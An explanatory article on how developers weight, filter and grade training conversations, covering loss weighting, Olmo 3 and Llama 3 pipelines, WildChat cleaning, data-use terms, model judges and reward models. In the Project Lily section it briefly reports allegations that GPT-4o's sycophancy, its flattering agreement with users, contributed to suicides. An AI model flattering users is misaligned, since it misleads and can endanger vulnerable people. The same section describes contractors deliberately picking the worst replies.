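# How AI developers grade training conversations, and how giving the best ones more weight changes what models learn

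## How a model learns from a conversation, and what a weight is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, including training conversations, which are exchanges between a user and an assistant. Some of these conversations come from real users, contractors wrote others, and language models generated many more. Developers usually attach type labels, which record a conversation's topic or task, such as coding or medical advice, and quality scores, which rate numerically how good it is as training material. They then let some conversations count for more than others in training, and how much an example counts is called its weight.

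The companies behind the best-known assistants publish little about the weights they use. Most of the public evidence comes from open projects and academic experiments. Many of these used web pages rather than conversations, and models far smaller than the commercial ones.

### From a conversation to a parameter update

Before training, software turns the conversation into a single string. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training assistants, Nathan Lambert shows the usual layout. Each turn has a marker for its speaker, starting with the system (background instructions), then the user, then the assistant, and any later turns follow in the same string. The software splits the string into tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It bases these probabilities on the actual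 preceding tokens rather than its own guesses, so a computer can process all the positions at once.

The loss measures the size of the model's error. For one token it is `-ln p`, where `p` is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right token, and it rises steeply as `p` approaches zero. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), an average loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the right token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

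Training lowers the loss by changing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A large model has billions of them. Calculus shows whether raising or lowering each one slightly would increase the loss, and a routine called the optimiser moves it a little the other way. In its simplest form the step is `new parameter = old parameter - learning rate * gradient`, where the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Lambert gives 0.0003 as an example of a learning rate for the first stage of training and 0.00001 for training on conversations, with perhaps 256 sequences sharing each step. One conversation, processed once, therefore moves the parameters very little.

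In supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate an assistant's replies, developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, because an assistant needs to answer questions, not write them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives an early formula for this, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and by 0 if it does not. The model still uses the user's words as context for its predictions, but it isn't trained to reproduce them. So if a user explains a new idea and the assistant replies "Good point", fine-tuning makes the model more likely to say "Good point" but doesn't directly teach it the idea.

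### The weight of an example

That factor of 1 or 0 is the simplest case of a weight. The general form is:

`L = sum(w_i * loss_i) / sum(w_i)`

Here `i` numbers the examples, `loss_i` is the error on example `i`, `w_i` is its weight, `sum` adds over all the examples, and `L` is the single number that the optimiser reduces. If two conversations have losses of 2.0 and 1.0, equal weights give an `L` of 1.5, while weights of 3 and 1 give (6 + 1) / 4, or 1.75. More importantly, the first conversation's gradient now has three-quarters of the weight in the average instead of half, whether the developer repeats the conversation or multiplies its loss. The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so only their ratios matter, and weights of 300 and 100 would have the same effect as 3 and 1.

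The letter `i` can also number single tokens. If the software averages over tokens, a reply of 2,000 tokens counts twenty times as much as a reply of 100, though nobody chose to favour it. Some training software corrects for this by weighting by example, according to No Starch Press, which adds that the per-token default works well in most cases. "Equal weight" can therefore mean equal weight per token or per example, even before any quality scores are applied.

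Engineers also use "weights" to mean the network's parameters, as in "open-weight model", a model whose parameters anybody can download. Training sets the values of these parameters, which are part of the finished model. The weight `w_i` applies to a piece of training data. The developer chooses it, or chooses the rule that produces it, and it is not used after training ends.

The conventional weights, 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's, come more from habit than from evidence. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training replies were short, a small weight on the user's tokens (0.01 to 0.5) improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, testing 35 combinations of user and assistant weights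 on each of 15 pairings of a model (1 to 8 billion parameters) with a dataset of instructions and answers. The best combination beat the conventional one in all 15 pairings, by 6.55% on average. That average overstates the benefit, because the best of 35 settings, picked after the scores are in, will nearly always beat one fixed setting. But the gains ranged from 0.45% to 20.25%, and the larger ones are hard to attribute to luck.

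### Where conversations enter training

Training happens in stages, and conversations play a different part in each. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used it.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other general text. The sources include no collections of chatbot conversations, but conversations indirectly affected the choice of web pages. To help decide which pages to keep and which to repeat, the team trained a quality classifier, a small, fast model that scores text by how much it resembles examples of good text. Some of those examples came from UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations.

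Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data, though the term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). The Olmo 3 mix had 100 billion tokens. About 6% of it was instruction data, with 1.1% from Tülu 3, a set of prompts with assistant replies, and 5% from Flan, an older collection of tasks written as instructions. The team removed the markers that identify each speaker. In a trial that kept them, the model printed the markers in its own answers, which the software could then no longer read properly, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49 to 0. Without the markers, the data seems to have helped. A mix with instruction data and worked reasoning averaged 50.7 on the team's tests, compared with 48.8 for a mix of the same size without them.

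In supervised fine-tuning, all the data is conversations. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million prompts with replies. About 83,000 of the prompts came from real users through WildChat, and the team had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new replies to them.

Reinforcement learning comes last. Sharon Zhou, in an O'Reilly series on training assistants, describes it as learning by trial and feedback, whereas supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a program or a model judge (a language model with written grading instructions) scores each one. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Conversations supply only the prompts, and WildChat provided about 7,000 of the roughly 105,000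 used for Olmo 3. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 also went through preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. The team again took users' questions from WildChat, but had other models answer them.

### Memorisation and generalisation

The loss on a conversation can fall because the model memorises the conversation, storing it closely enough to reproduce it or its specific content. It can also fall because the model generalises, learning something that helps with material outside the training data. Suppose a conversation mentions that a village library closes at 4.15 on Thursdays. No rule leads to that fact, so the model can only memorise it. A model that has learned addition, however, can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in training. Researchers usually test for generalisation with new tasks or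 with held-out loss, the average prediction error on text they kept out of training.

From the outside it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. A model that prints the number may have stored the text, or it may have done the arithmetic. Their way out is to count bits:

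`memorisation = H(x | reference) - H(x | reference, trained model)`

Here `x` is the text and `H` is the length of its shortest encoding, which they estimate from the probabilities that the models give to the text. The reference is a larger model that has trained on much more data and stands in for general knowledge. If the reference needs 40 bits to encode the sentence about the library and the trained model needs only 10, the trained model has memorised 30 bits. A reference that can do arithmetic needs few bits for the power of 2, so almost none of it counts as memorised. The result depends on the choice of reference. If the larger model has also stored a fact, as it surely has with the capital of France, the formula counts that fact as general knowledge. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) names five rival definitions, so figures from different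 studies do not always measure the same thing.

### What "quality" means

Developers give more weight to high-quality conversations, but there is no agreed definition of quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) treats it as the absence of noise. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores text on eleven dimensions, including language, knowledge and factual accuracy. No Starch Press defines it as "appropriateness", meaning that examples show the behaviour the developer wants, in the right format and at the right difficulty. These definitions can give different results for the same text. For example, a forum reply full of typos is noisy but may contain the one correct fix for a bug.

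Still, each of them lets a grader score a text on its own. Sang Michael Xie argues in *What is data quality?* (2024) that no such score can capture what developers want, because a text's value depends on what else is in the dataset. If the best document on the web existed in a million copies, a developer who picked the million highest-scoring documents would get only copies of that document. Removing duplicates would fix this case but not the general problem.

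Xie proposes measuring the quality of the data-generating process, meaning the sources, filters and mixing rules that produce a dataset. A process's quality is the average test score of models trained on the datasets it produces, for a fixed type of model, training procedure and budget. Xie objects to scoring a single dataset by training a model on it and testing that model, because the score varies with the luck of the sample and ignores the known regularity that datasets of different sizes from the same source give predictable results. On this view a single conversation has no quality of its own, and the ranking of two processes can reverse when the tests change, for example from law to code.

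Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and averaged 70.3 on their tests. When they trained it further to imitate replies from Qwen3 32B, a model that averaged 83.2, its score dropped to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer the same replies over those of a much weaker model, its score rose to 72.9.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data of 1-billion-parameter models. The more they added, the more toxic the models were before any correction. But the added text also made toxicity easier to remove afterwards, using a method that adjusts the network's internal signals as it generates text. After this correction, models trained on more 4chan text were, up to a point, less toxic than models trained on none.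 The study used forum text and small models, and the benefit appears only if developers apply the correction. Even so, the result complicates the case for simply giving 4chan posts a low score.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages that a classifier had scored as similar to a trusted set of text. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on school science questions, so the scores were useful. But with most trusted sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the trusted text, which contradicts the usual explanation of why the scores help.

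Xie's measure is still hard to use. Nobody can train a separate model to grade each of ten million conversations, so developers still use scores for single conversations as an easier substitute. For whole datasets, Ettinger and colleagues came closer to Xie's measure with short trial runs, typically on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, which they compared with runs on web text alone. One candidate, a set of Reddit threads that a model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2, so whether the data is good depends on which exam matters more to the developer. Xie also concedes that a developer who chooses data by test results is in effect letting the test leak into the training. Xie answers that the real test is what users do with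 the model, and that developers should keep a second set of tests that they don't use to choose data.

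## Where training conversations come from and how they are sorted by type

A single training example can combine a user's question, a model's reply and a contractor's judgment of the reply. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI lists information that its users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" among its main sources of training information. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote.

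### Users, contractors and models

Chats with real users show what people ask for and how they phrase it, including typos, missing context and changes of mind. Companies keep these chats private, so academic work relies heavily on WildChat, which researchers collected by giving free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The version that most studies use covers April 2023 to May 2024, when the available models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are much weaker than today's assistants.

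Contractors can fill gaps that users leave. A developer can pay a pharmacist to write careful answers about drug doses, or order a few hundred conversations in Welsh. Contractors also rank replies written by models, which is quicker than writing them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used both contractors and models to produce training data for a family of open-weight models. Contractors supplied prompts and rankings. The current model then wrote typically 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, and a reward model, trained on the rankings to score replies, picked the best one for fine-tuning.

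Models can write the user's side too. The usual method is to tell an assistant to play a user, but these simulated users tend to be too cooperative and well organised. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained 3-billion-parameter assistants by reinforcement learning on simulated conversations, changing only the simulated user, and then had 283 people chat with the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the same assistant without this training, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat won 58.1%.

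Using a bigger model to play the user did not close the gap. On a separate set of real users' tasks, the two assistants differed most in creative writing, role play and editing, and did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Generated users may therefore be good enough for questions that have a right answer, though the study covered only English and small assistants.

### Which chats the companies may use

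Under its current terms, OpenAI may train on what people type into the personal versions of ChatGPT, the replies, and any images or files, depending on the user's settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out affects only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats unless the user saves them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for sharing the full environment it works in, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect it.

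By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare plans or from its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Organisations can opt in to sharing their content.

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from personal Claude accounts with the user's permission. The change did not apply to its commercial plans or API. Under its 2025 terms, Google could train on consumer Gemini chats while a setting called "Keep Activity" was on. The terms ruled out training on chats in the business version and on the paid API, but not on the free API tier. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' public posts and their questions to its assistant, Meta AI. Users could object through a form, and Meta excluded private messages between friends. That month, Meta also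 promised developers that it would not train on what they sent through its Llama API.

These terms establish only what a company may do. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If each user had one chat a week, it would take about half an hour to collect 2.3 million chats, the number of prompts in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning set. OpenAI could discard nearly all its chats and still have enough for a set that size, but it doesn't say in either of its two help pages on the subject what share of chats it uses or how it picks them.

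### Project Lily

Some of the picking and grading became public in September 2026, when *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The report draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels, real prompts and the rating system, and on an interview with someone who works on the prompts.

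A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Under one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to the documents, contractors also train ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less ready to flatter and agree. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

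Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the chats reach them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references. Contractors also see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person, above some prompts. The summary can reveal the user's past requests and where they may live. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

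Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review as well. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that the company limits this to users who switch the setting on and removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about the contractors, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Its current page on consumer data lists improving models among the reasons staff and outside providers may read chats, unless the user has opted out.

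A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described other projects for OpenAI, some with more than ten thousand contractors. The companies that hire them forbid the use of AI, and two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs over it. One of the contractors admitted to using AI. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which OpenAI's project documents describe as unreliable. So some of the data that a developer labels "human" will come from a model, and outsiders don't know how much.

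Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about picking replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices add noise, and deliberately bad ones also cancel honest votes. If 10 raters in 100 always pick the worse of two replies and the rest always pick the better, the better reply wins by 80 votes instead of 100. That would rarely change the result if many people rated the same replies, but it easily could if only one person did. The contractor knew that hundreds of others were rating too and doubted that the sabotage made much difference.

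Cox does not report what OpenAI does with the ratings. OpenAI probably uses them to train a reward model or for preference tuning, since comparing several replies to one prompt is the standard way to collect data for either. If so, the user's conversation would supply the prompt, and the model would learn from the contractors' judgement of new replies.

### How Meta sorted conversations for Llama 3

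Human ratings are too slow and expensive for millions of conversations, so developers automate most of the sorting. Grattafiori and colleagues described this process in unusual detail in 2024. Their models are long out of date, but the steps are still a good guide to how such a pipeline works.

Meta first used simple rules to clean up its training conversations. Early batches had too many emojis and exclamation marks, and too many replies that began by apologising, so the team removed or edited some examples and limited the share of others. It then fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, to label every conversation with a broad topic, such as "mathematical reasoning", and a narrow one, such as "geometry and trigonometry".

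Meta then used two automatic graders to assess quality. The reward model scored every conversation, and the top quarter counted as high quality. A version of Llama 3 graded general English conversations on a three-point scale for accuracy, following instructions and tone, and coding conversations on a two-point scale for bugs and for meeting the user's intention. Only conversations with full marks from Llama 3 counted as high quality. The two graders' ratings often differed, and Meta kept a conversation if either grader rated it high quality.

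A conversation passes if either grader approves it, so the filter lets through more conversations than either grader would alone. The reward model approves 25% of conversations. If the model judge independently gives full marks to 30%, both would approve 7.5%, and together they would let through 25 + 30 - 7.5, or 47.5%. Meta found that the combination caught more of the good examples in an internal test set than either grader alone, but one grader's mistaken approval is enough to let a bad conversation in.

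Meta also wanted harder examples, so it had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale. It also had the 70-billion-parameter version count the separate intentions in each prompt, assuming that prompts with more intentions are more complex.

The last step removed near-duplicates. Software turned each complete conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped conversations with similar lists. Within each group it sorted them by:

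`priority = quality score * difficulty score`

It then went down the list and kept a conversation only if it was not too similar to earlier ones in that group. For example, one of two near-identical conversations about renewing a French visa might have a quality of 3 and a difficulty of 1, and the other a quality of 2 and a difficulty of 3. Their priorities would be 3 and 6, so the harder conversation would be kept even though its answer is worse. A third conversation in the group, about appealing against a refused visa, could be kept with a priority of 2 if it was different enough from both. At this step, the scores determine which of several similar conversations stays, and an unusual conversation doesn't need a high score.

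Meta's final fine-tuning mix was 52.66% general English, 21.19% reasoning and tool use, 14.89% code, 8.14% exam-style questions, 3.01% other languages and 0.11% very long documents. Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times and used less of others. It did not publish which sources these were or how often it repeated them.

### Intent tags and a budget for each subject

Meta's method for counting intentions comes from *#InsTag*, a 2023 paper by Lu, Yuan and colleagues. A model reads a request and writes a short tag for each thing the user wants. "Write a polite email in Spanish asking my landlord to fix the boiler, in under 100 words" might get tags for email writing, Spanish, politeness and a length limit. Because the model makes up its own tags, many are rare or mean the same thing as others. The InsTag team dropped the rare tags and merged the synonyms, leaving about 6,600.

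The number of different tags in a dataset shows how varied it is, and the average number per request shows how complex the requests are. To test whether these measures help in choosing training data, Lu and colleagues sorted requests by their number of tags and picked each one that added a tag missing from those already picked. On the MT-Bench test, models trained on only 6,000 examples chosen this way beat open models of the time that had trained on far more conversations. A model grades the answers in MT-Bench, so the result depends partly on which answers that model tends to score highly.

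The number of tags is a crude measure of difficulty. A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes might get only one tag, though the proof is harder to write than the email to the landlord. This is one reason to rate difficulty separately, as Meta does.

Type labels also let a developer choose each subject's share of the training mix, which would otherwise depend on what people asked about most. If coding makes up half of a collection and the developer wants it to be 15% of the mix, each coding conversation needs a relative weight of 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.3. If medical questions make up 1% and the target is 4%, each one needs a weight of 4. A medical conversation would then count more than thirteen times as much as a coding one, before any adjustment for quality.

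Real users' conversations can be about as varied as those of invented users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used internet addresses to group WildChat conversations into 98,334 approximate users. They had a model list facts and preferences for each user, then measured the average difference between users, where a higher score means more variety. WildChat as a whole scored 0.656, while three datasets of invented users scored between 0.649 and 0.706. One reason WildChat isn't more varied is that a large proportion of its users talk only about coding.

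Zhang and colleagues then kept only English-speaking users with at least 3 conversations and 15 turns and no signs of automated or malicious use, which left 16,573. From these they chose a varied set of 5,000, which scored 0.737. A higher score was expected because they selected for variety, but it shows that the original data contained this variety among a great many similar chats.

Automatic labels are less reliable on real conversations than on synthetic ones. When Zhang and colleagues had people check the facts the model had listed about users, the share with problems was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations. In one typical error, the model concluded that a user had five years of marketing experience, when the user had only asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant. Topics are probably easier to label correctly than facts about users, but a topic classifier could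 make the same kind of mistake and file a novelist's question about poisons under medicine.

### A worked example: cleaning WildChat-1M

Suh and colleagues give exact counts for each step of their data cleaning, which companies rarely do. To train their simulated user, they started with a public version of WildChat-1M whose creators had already removed conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic. They cleaned WildChat-4.8M, a larger and later collection, the same way.

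| Conversations left after each step | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Removing exact duplicates | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| Removing overlap with WildChat-1M | not needed | 2,110,103 |
| Keeping only English | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| Removing formulaic requests | 301,396 | 247,830 |

The largest cut to WildChat-1M removed 351,914 conversations because of their language, regardless of quality. The team was building an English-speaking simulator, and a developer who wanted a multilingual assistant would have kept them.

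The step for formulaic requests removes a conversation if the user's first message contains any run of seven words that appears more than 100 times in the whole collection. It is meant to catch prompts that people copy from one another. This step removed 36% of the remaining conversations in WildChat-1M and 76% in WildChat-4.8M. WildChat-4.8M started almost four times as large as WildChat-1M but ended up smaller.

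This rule is harsher than Meta's. Meta kept the best of a group of similar conversations, whereas Suh and colleagues dropped every conversation that matched. The phrase "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, so if it is common enough, the rule drops every conversation that starts with it, even if the rest of the request is unique. That may be acceptable for a simulator that has to sound like a person typing, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant, which has to answer popular requests as well as rare ones.

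The team then used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to write a short summary of what the user wanted in each remaining conversation, much as the contractors do in Project Lily. They split WildChat-1M into 268,636 conversations for training, 14,142 for checking progress and 18,618 for the final test. They split by user, so all conversations from one internet address went into the same part. If one person's chats had been in both the training and the test data, the model could have scored well by memorising that person's habits.

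The team didn't grade the assistant's replies in any of these steps. Grading them was unnecessary because the simulator was learning to write the user's messages, and a conversation with a wrong answer can still be a good example of how a user writes. The team computed the loss only on the user's messages, whereas developers usually compute it only on the assistant's replies.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

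More recent reports describe many of the same steps, usually in less detail. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues labelled fine-tuning prompts by topic, using categories from a study of how people use ChatGPT. They removed or thinned out requests that were no use to a text-only model, such as those for images, along with excess plain greetings. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA (2025) took chat prompts from WildChat and a similar public collection and had open-weight models write new replies. The team discarded malformed examples and those in which the model's reasoning got stuck repeating itself.

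The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling on a much larger scale. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text by field, educational value, safety and other traits. For fine-tuning on reasoning, they labelled each question by subject to balance the subjects. They also dropped questions that an older model could answer correctly without reasoning at length.

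The Chinese company Moonshot took a similar approach in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). It used tags to find subjects that its reinforcement learning data covered poorly, and it kept problems that its own model solved some of the time but not always. This measures difficulty by how a model performs, which is more convincing than a count of tags or a judge's opinion, but it requires an answer that software can check. A conversation about whether to move in with a partner has no such answer, so developers still have to rely on judgement for ordinary chat.

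As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no quality weights for the conversations they train on. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have described their filters, but not all the thresholds and repeat counts an outsider would need to work out a given conversation's weight. Olmo 3 is an exception because anyone can count how often an example appears in its public training data.

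## Scoring conversations with human and model judges

A model judge is usually an ordinary chat model. The developer sends it a single prompt containing a rubric that defines each score, followed by the conversation and a request for an answer in a fixed format. The judge replies in text, often with a few sentences of reasoning, and a program extracts the score.

### A rubric

Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Invent a Dataset*, printed the full instructions for a judge that decides which examples belong in a fine-tuning dataset. It scores the prompt and the reply separately, from 0 to 10. In paraphrase:

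| Prompt score | Meaning | Reply score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | 0 | Empty |
| 1–2 | No recognisable task | 1 | Unreadable, or too wrong to use |
| 3–4 | A topic, but too little detail | 2 | Major gaps or significant errors |
| 5–6 | A clear task with little context | 3–5 | Accurate and reasonably complete, but shallow |
| 7–8 | Useful context and a clear goal | 6–8 | Thorough, well organised, covers caveats |
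| 9–10 | Expert instructions that anticipate problems | 9–10 | Goes usefully beyond the question |

A third score measures whether the example fits the dataset the developer asked for. An example in the wrong language gets at most 2, and one that breaks an explicit rule about length or format gets at most 3. The judge returns the three scores, a yes or no on relevance, and a reason of up to 30 words.

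With separate scores, a good answer to a badly worded question still scores high, and the developer can decide how much the question matters. Some of the rubric's preferences are debatable. It gives "Explain machine learning" as an example of a prompt that scores 3 or 4, but people often type requests like that into chatbots, and a strict threshold on the prompt score would remove them. A correct answer without much depth scores at most 5, unless the developer asked for short answers. If the developer used these scores as weights, the model would learn mostly from elaborate replies.

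In this format the judge writes its reason after the numbers, so unless it reasons privately first, the reason can only justify numbers already written. Other judge prompts ask for the reasoning first, but the evidence that explanations help is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings of the content of single turns. When the judges also had to give an explanation, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.23 for a yes-or-no judge and rose only from 0.26 to 0.28 for a judge with a five-point scale.

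Combining several judgements looks more promising. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) had three models score each conversation with each of four versions of a rubric, then averaged the 12 scores. On 500 conversations that experts had also scored, the average's error was 8% to 13% lower than that of the best single version, depending on the criterion.

### Reward models

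A reward model, like the one Meta trained on contractors' rankings, is usually a language model too, but its output is a single number instead of text. The usual training formula turns the difference between two replies' scores into a probability:

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B - score_A))`

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the model predicts that people would choose the first reply 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a reward score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. That is presumably why Meta kept the top quarter of conversations by reward score for Llama 3, while it could require the maximum score from the model judge.

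A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing the rubric. Changing a reward model's criteria takes new comparisons and more training, because the model learns them from whatever distinguished the chosen replies from the rejected ones, including habits that nobody intended to reward. However, a reward model takes less compute to run because it doesn't generate text.

In 2026 several companies released typed decision models, which take a question in ordinary language, as a judge does, but return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of them in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* and found that a 2026 chat model typically costs 37 times as much. At the prices they paid, a million comparisons would cost $7,280 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $40 with Jev, one of the eight.

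### A reply, a turn or a whole conversation

Grading one reply to one prompt is the simplest approach. Grading a turn means grading a reply in light of everything before it, and grading a conversation means giving the whole exchange one score. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, and the assistant suggests a satay sauce in the sixth turn. The recipe may be an excellent reply to the sixth message, and a judge that sees only that message has no reason to mark it down. A judge that sees the whole conversation could catch the mistake. But if it grades each turn and averages the scores, the conversation still gets 7.7 when the satay reply scores 1 and the other five score 9.

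For longer conversations, Singh and colleagues have the judge score only the last prompt and reply, but assess relevance across the whole exchange. Scoring only the last reply is risky if the developer then trains on all the assistant's turns, because a wrong answer in the second turn gets the same weight as the good one at the end.

### Choosing whole conversations in two stages

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) introduces a method for selecting whole conversations. The researchers used it to pick 10,000 of the 54,456 conversations in the Baize dataset.

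The first stage looks only at the user's messages and aims to cover many topics. Software turns each message into a list of numbers, as in Meta's search for near-duplicates, averages the lists for each conversation, and sorts the conversations into 1,000 clusters. Within a cluster it picks one conversation at a time, always the one with the highest value of:

`0.5 * similarity to the cluster's centre - 0.5 * similarity to the closest one already picked`

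The first term favours typical requests, and the second avoids near-copies. This stage keeps half of each cluster. Each cluster also gets a share of the final 10,000 proportional to its size, so thousands of chats about Python can't displace a dozen about tenancy law.

In the second stage, a small language model checks the assistant's side. It rates from 0 to 2 whether each reply has the form that the question calls for, such as steps for a how-to question, and the software drops conversations that average below 1. The model also lists the people, places and things in each reply, from which the software calculates:

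`turn score = share the user has mentioned + share new to the assistant's replies`

Say a user asks about a boiler and a plumber, and the reply mentions the boiler, the plumber, a pressure valve and a warranty. Two of the reply's four items come from the question, and if only the boiler came up in earlier replies, three of the four are new. The turn then scores 2/4 + 3/4, or 1.25. The first share falls when the assistant wanders off topic, and the second falls when it repeats itself. The formula counts new items whether or not they are real. The conversations with the highest average scores in each cluster make up the final set.

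Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on this set and on sets chosen with other methods. They ranked ten options, including no fine-tuning, on 12 measures from three tests. The table gives the average rank of six of these options, where 1 is best.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 7.25 |
| All conversations | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| 10,000 at random | 6.92 | 5.58 |
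| 10,000 with the best overall grade from a judge | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| 10,000 with the best grade for consistency | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| 10,000 from the two-stage method | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The ranks make the differences look larger than they are. On one test, a judge gave Llama 3 8B an average of 8.16 out of 10 when it was trained on the two-stage set, 8.09 when it was trained on all the data and 8.00 when it was trained on the random set. The advantage was clearer late in long conversations. After the tenth turn, the two-stage method scored 0.554 for mentioning the same things as a reference answer, compared with 0.538 for the best rival shown. That measure is close to what the method selects for, so it may overstate the method's advantage.

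On TopDial, a test of dialogues with a set task, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's average score on one of the judge's measures from 7.71 to 7.32 with the two-stage set, and to 7.22 or less with the other sets. GPT-4o also labelled the errors in conversations that only one method had picked. Those picked by the two-stage method were more often free of errors, by 5 to 9.5 percentage points, but contradicted themselves about as often as those picked by other methods.

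### How accurate judges are

To test a judge of whole conversations, researchers need to know in advance which conversation is better. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report, with a deliberate flaw in one turn of one conversation. There are seven kinds of flaw, including contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an instruction and guessing what an ambiguous question means. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

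Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed automatic checks. The team then removed pairs on which all 21 judges had the same result, 17 that people found faulty, and the hardest 5%, where wrong labels were most common. That left 652 pairs. People had checked only 120 pairs and found about one in seven faulty, so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong too.

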